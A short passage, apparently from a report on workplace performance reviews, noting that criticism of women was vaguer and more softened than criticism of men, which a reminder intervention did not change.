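The reviews did differ by gender in ways the reminder was not designed to change. Comments on women's weaknesses were less specific than comments on men's and contained more phrases that soften criticism, such as "I think", even when the managers had equally good ratings. A woman who receives only gentle and vague criticism may find it harder to improve, even if the rest of her review praises her in agentic terms.
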